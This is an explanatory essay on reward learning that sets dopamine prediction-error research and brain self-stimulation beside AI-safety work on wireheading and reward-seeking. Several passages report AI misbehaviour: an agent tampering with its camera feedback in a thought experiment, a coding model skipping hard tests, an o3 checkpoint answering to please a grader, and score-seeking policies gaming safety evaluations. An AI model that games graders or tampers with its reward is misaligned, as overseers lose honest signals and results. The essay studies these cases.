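# Do learners pursue their own value signal? Evidence from dopamine, brain self-stimulation and addiction

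## What it would mean for a learner to pursue its own value signal

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Engineers train AI systems this way. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have gathered evidence that brains learn what things are worth by a similar method, with the chemical messenger dopamine carrying one of the quantities that the computer algorithms use. People and animals therefore provide evidence about whether any learner of this kind comes to want the things that brought reward or the reward itself.

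The evidence seems mixed. Rats with an electrode in the right part of the brain will press a lever for hours to switch on the current, and some people who try heroin end up organising their lives around it. Yet most people who know that heroin feels wonderful turn it down without feeling that they are making a sacrifice. Their refusal doesn't settle whether they care about anything besides pleasure, because a person who cared only about total lifetime pleasure might also decline heroin, since addiction would lower the total. So it helps to be exact about what "the reward itself" could mean.

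### The parts of a learner

Suppose a woman walks into a café for the first time, expecting little, and the coffee is excellent. The *reward* measures how good that moment is. In a machine it is a number, but in a brain it is probably the combined effect of many signals (taste, warmth, caffeine, company) rather than a single quantity that an experimenter could measure with a probe.

Her *value estimate* for the café is a learned prediction of the total future reward from going there. It was low before her first visit. The difference between what she found and what she expected is the *prediction error*, which corrects the estimate. On the first visit it was large and positive. After a dozen visits, the coffee is as rewarding as it was on the first day, but the prediction error is almost zero because her estimate is now accurate. If the barista burns the coffee on the thirteenth visit, the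 error becomes negative and the estimate falls.

Before her first good cup of coffee, she turned left out of the front door, had a vague thought about breakfast, heard a song on the radio and arrived during a particular barista's shift. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which of these thoughts, cues or actions the reward strengthens. This process can strengthen the wrong one. For example, she may go on preferring that barista even though the coffee was good because of the beans.

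The *policy* is the part of the learner that chooses actions, such as turning left out of the front door at half past eight. The *critic* is the part that produces value estimates. (A policy paired with a critic is also called an actor.) A critic is useful to a policy mainly because rewards come late. Ten minutes of walking and queuing separate the left turn from the first sip, and a policy that learned from the sip alone would have to spread the credit over everything in between. Once the café has a high value estimate, seeing its sign raises the learner's estimate, and that rise can act as feedback on the step just taken. The critic also subtracts what the learner already expected, so the two hundredth good coffee doesn't change the policy, while a merely decent cup weakens a habit that usually brings a better one. In the standard actor-critic design, the policy receives the prediction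 error instead of the reward itself. This error strengthens actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and weakens those that turned out worse.

None of this requires the learner to have any idea of reward. The woman can come to walk to the café every morning thinking about coffee and never about a signal in her brain. Whether a learner forms such an idea, and whether its policy comes to be guided by it, are further questions.

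### Four things to want

The meaning of "want" is unclear when the learner may be a rat or a program. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on what will drive the decisions of AI systems, gives a minimal definition that fits both. A learner seeks X to the extent that something in it favours the actions it expects to lead to X. This is a model for predicting choices, and it does not imply that a desire exists as a distinct thing inside the learner.

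In that thin sense the woman could want at least four things from the café. She could want the outcome in the world, which is a cup of good coffee inside her, or the reward, which is the brain event that the coffee sets off. She could also want a high value estimate, which is the state of expecting good things, or the experience, which is the pleasure of drinking the coffee. (The prediction error might be a fifth, but a learner that pursued it would be pursuing pleasant surprises, which fade as the estimate catches up, unless an electrode or a drug produces the error directly.) On an ordinary morning she gets all four more or less together, and people rarely distinguish them in everyday speech, but for any two of them, it is possible to get one without the other.

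*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, uses a thought experiment to distinguish outcome from reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An AI agent watches the box through a camera, and its reward is the number the camera records. If a sheet of paper with a 1 on it is placed between the box and the camera, the agent receives the maximum reward even though the world has not changed.

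A learner's value estimate stops matching the outcome whenever the world changes without the learner knowing. If the café changes hands overnight and the new owner buys cheap beans, the woman still sets off the next morning with her estimate as high as before.

Reward and the value estimate differ during every visit. At the door, the estimate is high although no reward has come. By the last mouthful, the estimate is low because little reward remains to come, even though the food is still rewarding. The estimate can also change without any reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes a person who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without having taken a bite.

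The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) separates outcome from experience in *Reward is not the optimization target* by imagining a person about to eat pizza who must choose between the pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza. Turner guesses that most people would take the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. The example favors that answer because people eat pizza mostly for pleasure. If the choice were instead between a child who thrives and a pleasant false belief that the child thrives, many parents would probably choose the thriving child.

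Drug use separates a learner's experience from its value estimate. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a drug's pull, which is closer to a value estimate than to pleasure. On their theory, addiction amplifies "wanting" but not liking. Critics have taken the theory to require that liking falls. Robinson and Berridge reply that they see little evidence that it usually does, and that the gap between the two widens anyway because only "wanting" grows.

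The remaining distinction is between experience and reward. A simple program that learns noughts and crosses can receive a reward of 1 for every win, but few people would say it enjoys winning. The human evidence is less direct, because it concerns the prediction error, which dopamine bursts resemble more than they resemble reward. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), a review of the neuroscience, reports that drugs that block dopamine receptors and diets that cut dopamine release did not reduce people's ratings of how much they liked food, cocaine or heroin. They did reduce how much more people said they wanted. This is still strong evidence against the popular idea that dopamine is pleasure. It also complicates the puzzle about rats and heroin, because the rat is working for a signal that the electrode sets off, whereas the person who declines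 heroin is declining an experience they know by reputation.

### Tests for pursuit of the signal

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the café, such a customer would choose a button that triggers the coffee reward over a coffee that triggers no reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get more. Because the preference must be reliable, someone who would give up a pizza but not a friend for the signal is not a reward optimizer.

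A more graded test uses the notion of *wireheading*, which means raising one's own reward signal directly instead of bringing about whatever the signal normally tracks. (The name comes from the wire in the rat's brain.) Researchers distinguish two strengths of the urge:

- A *weak wireheading drive* is wanting a higher reward signal, other things equal.
- A *strong wireheading drive* is wanting a higher reward signal at any cost.

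An experimenter can detect the weak drive by offering two options with the same outcome but more reward in one, and the strong drive by steadily increasing what the learner must give up for the reward. A learner with a strong drive will meet Turner's definition whatever the task is, whereas one with a weak drive will choose the signal only over tasks it cares little about. A single choice therefore seldom shows which drive a learner has. An animal that presses a lever for current in an otherwise empty cage prefers the current to nothing, which is compatible with either drive. Distinguishing them requires observing how the choice changes as the alternative becomes more valuable, for example from a coffee to a day's food to a friendship.

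Applying this to people is complicated for two reasons. First, the usual proxy for a wireheading drive is the desire to feel good, which is a rough proxy because experience and reward can diverge. Second, a person has rejected the reward-only option only if they have encountered it and understand what it does.

A narrower notion, meant for AI models, is based on beliefs, whereas Turner's is based on choices. A model's *grader* is the program, person or other model that scores its outputs in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, which the paper takes to be an automated process, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition applies whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to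 something else, such as avoiding modification. The paper also treats reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations, since a model might reason about graders on coding tasks but never in ordinary chat.

A model can fit one of these notions without fitting the other. The same team's blog summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), mentions a coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests "skip". Such a model collects reward without doing the task, and if it does so reliably, it looks a lot like a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. But it may be skipping tests only out of a habit that was rewarded, without any beliefs about a grader.

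### Why ordinary behaviour does not settle the matter

In one experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, it behaved exactly like an agent pursuing the coin.

Training that favours agents for getting reward equally favours anything that always accompanies the reward. Turner points out that if the goal in a maze is the only red object there, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several different kinds of motivation that could all earn top scores in the same training. An AI system might seek reward, or something causally close to it. It might have a long-term goal and seek high scores because they keep the system in use.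 Or it might have a collection of narrower motives, each suited to a different part of the training. Systems with these different motivations would be hard to tell apart by score, but could act very differently after training.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that treats reward as information about its goal cannot settle for itself what that goal is. It may conclude that its makers were satisfied by the sending of the reward, and "no observation can refute that". In the box and camera example, every past reward fits both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. A curious agent can test the two hypotheses by putting paper between the box and the camera, and it will find that its reward follows what the camera sees. They argue that it will then work to control what the camera sees.

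That last step depends on the agent having tried to maximise reward from the start. Standard theory gives reward two jobs: it updates the value estimates, and it is the thing to maximise. De Font-Reaulx thinks that in natural minds reward does only the first job. On his view, a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind pursues basic value rather than reward. The analogy is with sight. Light on the retina updates a person's sense of how far away an object is, but the person perceives the distance, not the retina. A manufactured reward would then resemble an optical illusion, something to discount once you know where it comes from. This is an account of how a rational agent of that sort would behave, and a rat at a lever doesn't seem to discount anything. But it shows that two agents could share the same history and agree that the sheet of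 paper raises the number, while only one of them would put the paper up, because past rewards don't determine which quantity an agent pursues.

Electrodes and drugs are informative because they supply a brain with the value signal, or something like it, without the outcome that usually comes with it.

This ambiguity matters in practice for AI systems, because a policy that pursues good outcomes and one that pursues good scores look alike until it is possible to get the score without the outcome. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4. As in Turner's pizza example, the reward and the task favored different actions.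 The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

If the grader had rewarded odd numbers, both kinds of policy would have given an odd number, and their answers would not have distinguished them. Most safety evaluations have the same problem, because a policy that pursues good scores will try to score well on those too. More training would not obviously fix this, because a policy that correctly predicts its grader earns the same reward as one that does the right thing for the right reason, so there is no difference for training to penalise.

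## How dopamine and the striatum learn what things are worth

Psychologists had the core of the error-correction idea by the early 1970s. In a model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, an outcome changes what an animal expects only to the extent that it surprises the animal. The model treated each trial as a single unit and ignored the timing of events within it. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to update expectations from moment to moment. Their version, temporal-difference learning, was later used to build backgammon programs that played at master level. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how researchers then brought the rule back to biology, after finding that recordings from monkeys resembled its error term.

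### The temporal-difference rule

Two lines of arithmetic make up the rule:

> prediction error = reward + discount × next value − current value
>
> new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The current value is the learner's estimate for the situation it is leaving, and the next value is its estimate for the situation it is entering. The correction in the second line applies to the current value. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error the learner corrects in each update.

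Suppose a thirsty monkey hears a tone at an unpredictable moment and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 1, meaning no discounting. Because the monkey can't predict the tone, its value estimate for the time before the tone stays at about 0. Its estimate for the time after the juice is also 0, because no more reward follows.

On the first trial the tone has no value for the monkey yet, so the error when it sounds is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and adding half of that error to the tone's estimated value raises it to 0.5. On the second trial the tone produces an error of 0.5, because the monkey moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.5. The error from the juice falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

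| Trial | Value estimate for the tone beforehand | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Value estimate for the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The two errors add up to 1 on every trial with juice. Learning gradually moves the error from the juice to the tone, and after many trials nearly all of it occurs at the tone. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error at the time it was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the estimate for the tone falls by half.

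The error at the tone on the second trial comes before the juice, so it can serve as early feedback, as the sight of the café's sign did. If a flash of light starts to precede the tone, the flash will gain value from the error at the tone. In this way, the rule can build long chains of cues leading to a distant reward. But it takes the value of the reward itself as given, so it doesn't explain why juice is worth 1 to a thirsty monkey.

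### What dopamine neurons do

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, in two neighbouring clusters called the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of them send fibres to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from these neurons in macaques with the temporal-difference error. The neurons' firing followed the same pattern as the errors in the juice table. An unexpected reward made most of the neurons fire faster. Once a cue reliably predicted the reward, they responded to the cue and stayed at their usual rate when the reward came. If the predicted reward didn't come, their firing dipped, which matches the negative error on the table's fourth trial.

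These short bursts of dopamine activity last one or two hundred milliseconds, according to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. Other laboratories have since found the pattern in other species and with other recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa think it is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

Only 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the 1997 work behaved like an error signal. Later work found that dopamine neurons with different targets differ in their genes and in what they respond to. The error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum. The many replications are also somewhat less impressive because, as Dudhabhate and Costa point out, the dopamine signal mostly matches a simple temporal-difference model when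 such a model can solve the task. Discrepancies appear when animals do more complicated things.

One such discrepancy, reported in 2013, is that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully predicts, when the prediction error should stay flat. This ramp looks more like a value estimate or mounting motivation. But the prediction error depends on how much the value estimate changes from one moment to the next, so the error would also ramp up if the estimate rose in a steep enough curve near the goal. Researchers still disagree about whether the ramp reflects value, motivation or prediction error.

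### Switching the error on artificially

Recordings show only that dopamine activity correlates with prediction error. To test whether dopamine drives learning as that error is supposed to, experimenters have to trigger the dopamine signal when it would normally be absent and see whether the animal learns.

Leon Kamin discovered blocking in rats in the 1960s. For example, a rat learns that a tone predicts sugar water. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and gives the same sugar water. The rat can experience the tone and light together many times and still learn little about the light. The error account predicts this result because the tone already predicts the sugar water, so the error is close to zero and the light gains almost no value.

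In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tried to supply the missing error. They used optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an optical fibre in the brain can activate them. While the rats were learning about the tone and light together, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in one group's ventral tegmental area for one second, at 20 pulses per second, each time the sugar arrived. Another group received the same stimulation between trials. A third received laser pulses when the sugar arrived but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to them.

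All three groups behaved alike during this phase. The first time the light then came on alone, the rats that had received stimulation with their sugar spent clearly more time at the sugar port than either control group. Averaged over three trials, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), perhaps because the rats were already learning that the light alone brought nothing.

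In a companion experiment, Steinberg and colleagues tried to cancel a negative error. Rats that had learned to expect sugar water after a tone now got plain water. Control rats soon lost interest, but rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water kept coming to the port almost as they had for sugar. The next day, with the laser off, they were still quicker to come to the port than the controls, but the time the two groups spent there no longer differed.

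Another possible explanation for both results is that the stimulation made the drink more rewarding, and the rats learned normally from the larger reward. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats' preference did not shift. So in these experiments the dopamine burst seems to have acted as an error signal that corrects estimates, rather than as extra reward.

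An experiment in monkeys gave a similar result. Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, offered the animals a choice between two unfamiliar images. One led to juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons, the other to the same juice alone. The monkeys chose at random at first, but came to prefer the image with stimulation after about ten trials. The same thing happened repeatedly with new images, across 43 pairs in one monkey and 8 in the other. Laser pulses to the opposite side of the brain, where neurons were not light-sensitive, made no difference. The researchers also recorded from dopamine neurons in one monkey, and six of the eight neurons tested individually came to respond more strongly to the image that predicted stimulation. The artificial signal had moved from the outcome to the cue, as the error does in the juice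 table.

Stauffer and colleagues conclude that stimulation increased the value of the reward. But an artificial prediction error would produce the same choices by raising the value estimate for the image, even if the juice was no better than before. A preference between images fits both explanations, but the rats' indifference between the two flavours is some reason to favour the second.

A burst of dopamine at a cue could be a prediction error or a value estimate. In the juice table, the two are always equal at the tone, because the estimate beforehand is 0. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, tested which it was by silencing the burst at the start of an already learned cue during a blocking experiment. If the burst carries the prediction of sugar, silencing it should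 leave the sugar unpredicted, restore the error and let the rat learn about the added cue. Blocking still occurred, so the burst at the cue appears to be an error too.

It is harder to tell what animals learn from the error. A rat that goes to the port when the light comes on may have learned that the light is good, or that sugar follows the light. Steinberg's blocking result fits either explanation. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events go together, with and without reward. The rats linked the cues to the particular events that followed, even when those events were worth nothing to them, but the cues themselves did not become valuable. Other recordings also suggest that dopamine signals more than value. Some dopamine neurons respond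 when a reward is different in kind from the expected one but equally good, a case in which a temporal-difference model with a single value number would register no error.

So dopamine probably trains more than value estimates. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field may be moving to a richer theory in which dopamine still signals prediction errors, but the predictions cover many features of the world as well as value.

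### Value estimates in the striatum

The error signal corrects estimates of value, and the striatum is the usual candidate for where the brain holds them. It receives much of the dopamine and sends signals back to the midbrain.

For years the best-known evidence came from single neurons. In 2005 Kazuyuki Samejima and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that chose between two movements, each with its own changing chance of a good reward. The firing of many neurons in the striatum seemed to change with the value of one particular movement. Other groups found similar neurons in other tasks, usually between 10% and 40% of those they recorded.

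*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that the standard test for action-value neurons would find them almost anywhere. Values change slowly as an animal learns, and a neuron's firing rate also drifts slowly for unrelated reasons. Two such quantities often appear correlated over a session, just as two unrelated share prices can rise together for a year. The usual statistics treat every trial as independent evidence, which makes the coincidence look significant.

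The standard test classed 42% of simulated neurons as carrying the value of an action, even though their firing wandered at random. It also picked out 42% of simulated neurons that did carry one. When real recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats were compared with simulated values from an experiment the animals had never taken part in, the test still classed 36% of the motor cortex neurons and 23% of the auditory cortex neurons as carrying the value of an action.

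Next they reanalysed earlier recordings from the rat striatum and a neighbouring region. The ordinary test classified 32% of the neurons as carrying action values. A stricter test required a neuron's activity to match the values from its own session better than those from other days, and 3.6% of the neurons passed.

Their other objection is that neurons tracking the policy, meaning the probability of choosing each action, can be mistaken for value neurons. An animal can learn to choose well by strengthening successful actions directly, without estimating what any action is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner of this kind with neurons that tracked only its probability of choosing an action, and the standard test labelled 38% of them as value neurons. The probability of choosing an action rises and falls with its apparent value, so a policy neuron can easily correlate with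 one action's value strongly enough to pass the test, and with the other's too weakly to be detected.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), whose own earlier findings were at stake, replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They reanalysed recordings from 27 rats with several tests that allow for drift. Action-value signals shrank but stayed above chance in most of the areas they examined, including two of the three parts of the striatum. They did not find these signals in the third, the dorsolateral striatum, which is the upper outer part. They also argue that comparing a neuron's activity with values from other days' sessions is too strict a test, because the rewards followed much the same schedule every day, so values from different sessions resemble one another.

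On the policy objection, they found that many of the neurons tracked the sum of the two action values as well as their difference. A neuron that signals only which action to choose should track the difference and not the sum. The reply is persuasive on the broad claim that value-related signals exist. It gives less support to the claim that the striatum is specialized for action values, because the same signals also appeared in the frontal cortex and the hippocampus.

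### A critic and an actor?

According to a popular proposal, the critic is in the ventral striatum, the actor is in the dorsal striatum, and prediction errors carried by dopamine train both. In 2004 John O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people who either chose between options to earn rewards or received rewards without choosing. Activity in the ventral striatum followed prediction errors in both conditions, but activity in the dorsal striatum did so only when people had a choice. This is what one would expect if both regions learn from the errors but only the dorsal striatum uses them to adjust actions.

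The scans show where errors matter, but not that one region holds value estimates and the other a policy. More than twenty years later, Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) still described a closely related proposal, that the ventral striatum holds the values of situations and the dorsal striatum holds the values of actions, as prominent but not fully tested.

The evidence for the critic is now much stronger. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, removed natural reward from the experiment. Their mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials the researchers then stimulated dopamine fibres in one part of the nucleus accumbens. They set the stimulation strength to match the dopamine response to a drop of water.

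Over training, striatal neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor (D1 neurons) began to respond more to that odour, while neighbouring D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons showed no direct response to dopamine, so their activity looked like a learned prediction of the stimulation. The dopamine neurons developed a burst of firing at the odour and a dip when the stimulation did not come. Both were detectable but only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

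Campbell and colleagues then tested the reverse effect, that of D1 neurons on dopamine. They stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice with seven different patterns of light pulses and measured the dopamine response. Dopamine burst when D1 activity jumped and dipped when it stopped. A slow ramp up in D1 activity produced a small dopamine response, followed by a large dip at the end. These are the errors that the temporal-difference rule gives if D1 activity is the value estimate.

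The mechanism is simple enough to describe. A pulse of D1 activity first excites the dopamine neurons and, a moment later, inhibits them. At any instant, therefore, recent D1 activity pushes dopamine up while slightly older activity pushes it down, and what comes out is roughly the next value minus the current one. The balance of the two pushes also fixes the discount. The researchers estimated it at 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away count for about half as much as an immediate one. (Another laboratory's estimate, also from mice, was nearer 0.9.)

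In a last experiment, the researchers went back to ordinary rewards. They taught mice that an odour predicted water, then silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to predicted water rose sharply, while the response to unpredicted water did not rise and the response to the odour shrank. Removing the value estimate had moved the dopamine responses back towards those of the first trial in the juice table.

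This is good evidence that part of the striatum supplies the estimate that the dopamine neurons subtract, but it is weaker evidence about the actor. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the journalist Mesa (2026) quotes Costa, who objects that the conditioning experiment measured the mice's facial movements and says the case would be stronger with evidence that stimulation changes their choices. Naoshige Uchida, who led the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on this rule, or even on dopamine.

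### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents the most thorough challenge to the error account. On the error account, an animal learns how much reward tends to follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues propose that the animal instead starts from the reward and looks back in memory for whatever came before it more often than expected by chance.

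The two questions can have very different answers. For example, a bell might come before every win at a slot machine but still predict wins poorly, because only one bell in ten leads to a win. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that the theory also reproduces blocking and the other classic results, so those results don't distinguish it from the error account.

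They ran eleven tests on which the accounts disagree, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every animal. If dopamine signals the error, the response should instead have started high, because early drops are the most surprising, and fallen a little as the mice got used to the place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they had not been slow to discover that sugar is good.

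Other tests also conflicted with the error account. When a tone predicted sugar, dopamine responded to the tone long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, but the error account predicts that the two should develop together. When sugar no longer followed the tone, the mice soon stopped licking in response to it, but the dopamine response persisted.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment on extra rewards. Mice learned that odour A was followed by water 75% of the time. Some mice then began to receive extra water without warning, while others received the same amount but a new odour came before it. In both groups, odour A now came before only half of all the rewards. If mice learn by looking back from the water to what came before it, both groups should therefore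 have lost the same amount of confidence in A.

When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less after odour A, and the dopamine response to the odour dropped. When a second odour announced the extra water, the mice kept up their licking, and the dopamine response fell by less. The temporal-difference rule explains this because unannounced water gives the time between trials some value, so odour A marks a smaller increase. If the water is announced, the time between trials stays nearly worthless, and odour A still marks a large increase.

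However, the rule gives this answer only if the modeller makes the right assumptions about how the mouse divides up the task. A version that assumed the mouse could time everything perfectly wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. A theory with this much freedom can fit a lot of data after the fact. But Qian and colleagues found that neural networks trained with the temporal-difference rule arrived at a suitable description of the task by themselves. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes*, a 2025 commentary, takes the mouse result as reaffirming the error account. The experiment doesn't bear on the growing response to random drops of sugar, which remains awkward for that account.

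Researchers have long known that when a cue stops bringing reward, an animal stops responding but keeps the memory, and relearns quickly if the rewards return. In a later study from the backward-looking camp, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only the first tone, without sugar. Another group also heard the first tone without sugar, but continued to hear the second tone, which still brought sugar.

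When reward followed the first tone again, the mice in the simple condition relearned the link within a few trials. Those that had kept getting sugar after the other tone took as long as they had the first time, and 40% of them never relearned it. According to the backward-looking theory, every reward that arrives without the first tone weakens the memory that the tone comes before reward. Rewards weakened this memory even when they came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the tone. Suppressing dopamine neurons while the mice received those rewards protected the memory.

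Some error-based models can reproduce the basic difference between the groups by assuming that the mice infer they are in a new context and store a separate memory for it. These models have trouble with the delayed version, because the mice should have stored the old memory safely by then.

Jeong and colleagues place their result among theories in which dopamine controls how fast an animal learns. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) offers evidence against those theories. Rats in the task changed their learning rate as their uncertainty changed, but dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens did not vary with the learning rate. Neither side has refuted the other. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the backward-looking theory, told Mesa that the D1 circuit does not "totally rule out" his model,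 which also involves a difference between present and previous value.

### Errors about actions, and a spread of rewards

In mice, some dopamine neurons that project to the inner part of the dorsal striatum respond to the direction in which the animal chooses to move. In *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, Lee, Mattar and colleagues considered whether this response might be a reward prediction error specific to each action, and rejected the idea.

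Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some of these movement signals are a different kind of error. They argue that dopamine at the rear end of the striatum reflects the gap between the action an animal takes and how strongly its past behaviour in that situation predicted that action. If someone starts turning left out of the front door to get coffee, the first turn would produce a large error and the hundredth almost none, whether or not the coffee was good. Such a signal could build a habit through repetition alone. An animal would then come to do something reliably without having learned to value it, so behaviour that looks like desire may only be habit.

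Another revision keeps the reward error but uses it to learn the whole range of possible rewards, instead of a single number like the tone's value in the juice example. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), a research institute in Lisbon, compares using a single number to judging a meal without knowing the portion size or how long it will take to arrive. Its researchers and others have been studying how the brain might keep track of the whole range.

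A population of neurons can represent how variable a reward is if some learn faster from positive prediction errors and others from negative ones. For example, if a cue brings two drops of juice half the time and nothing otherwise, a neuron that learns equally from both kinds of error settles at a prediction of 1 drop, the average. A neuron that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 1.5, where its upward corrections (3 × 0.5) balance its downward ones (1 × 1.5). A neuron that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 0.5. If the cue always brought one drop, all three would settle at 1, so the spread of their predictions reflects how variable the reward is.

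*An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* reports something similar in mice. Neurons in the striatum carried information about the variability of the reward as well as its average, with D1 neurons favouring the high end of the range and D2 neurons the low end. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted the information about variability but left the average intact. This fits poorly with the simple account in which dopamine errors train value estimates. Either the average can persist without dopamine or something else can train it.

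### Seeking dopamine and seeking value

Researchers have not settled whether dopamine drives behaviour at the moment of its release as well as shaping later behaviour. The review *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* argues that its main role is in learning. The 2026 analysis *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* compares mice's licking with a cue's estimated value and with the dopamine error at the cue. It concludes that dopamine bursts drive the animal to respond as well as to learn.

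Even so, most of the evidence on the pathway to the nucleus accumbens suggests that dopamine mainly carries prediction errors, while activity in the striatum carries at least some of the value estimates that those errors correct. The popular phrase "seeking dopamine" doesn't distinguish between the two. A fully predicted drop of juice keeps its value but produces almost no prediction error, so a monkey that cared only about dopamine would have little reason to drink it.

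The 2026 memory experiment contains a small test of this. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons during rewarded trials, dopamine release at the sugar fell below its resting level. The mice drank as much as usual but licked less in anticipation of later rewards, as they should if the missing dopamine had lowered their estimates of those rewards. The continued drinking is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mice drank to get dopamine, but it is weak evidence because drinking sugar that is already at the mouth may be close to a reflex.

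An animal "seeks value", in the thin sense used so far, if it chooses the option with the highest estimated value, such as juice. It needs no idea of dopamine to do this. An animal seeks dopamine if it chooses an action because it expects the action to cause a dopamine burst. The two are easy to confuse when an action directly causes a burst, as when a rat presses a lever that stimulates its own dopamine neurons. Each press could raise the rat's value estimate for pressing. The rat would then return to the lever whether or not it wanted the burst, for the same reason that a monkey returns to an image that came with juice.

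## What animals do when they can trigger the dopamine signal themselves

Researchers discovered self-stimulation, in which rats switch on current in their own brains, because of a misplaced electrode. They discovered it four decades before anyone compared dopamine with a prediction error.

In 1953, at McGill University in Montreal, James Olds and Peter Milner were testing a theory that Milner had helped to develop. It held that good outcomes strengthen behaviour through activity in the reticular formation, a net of brainstem cells that controls arousal. But in the first tests, rats tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received current. Then one of Olds's rats did the opposite. Its electrode had missed the reticular formation and ended up at the base of the forebrain, according to Shizgal's review of the field, *Brain Stimulation Reward*. *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy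 of Sciences biographical memoir, describes how Olds let the rat wander in an open space and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to wherever it had received the last one.

In Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), rats could press a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. After about three hours, the researchers disconnected the lever to see whether the rats would stop pressing it. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, spent between 75% and 92% of the time pressing while the lever worked, and between 6% and 21% after it was disconnected.

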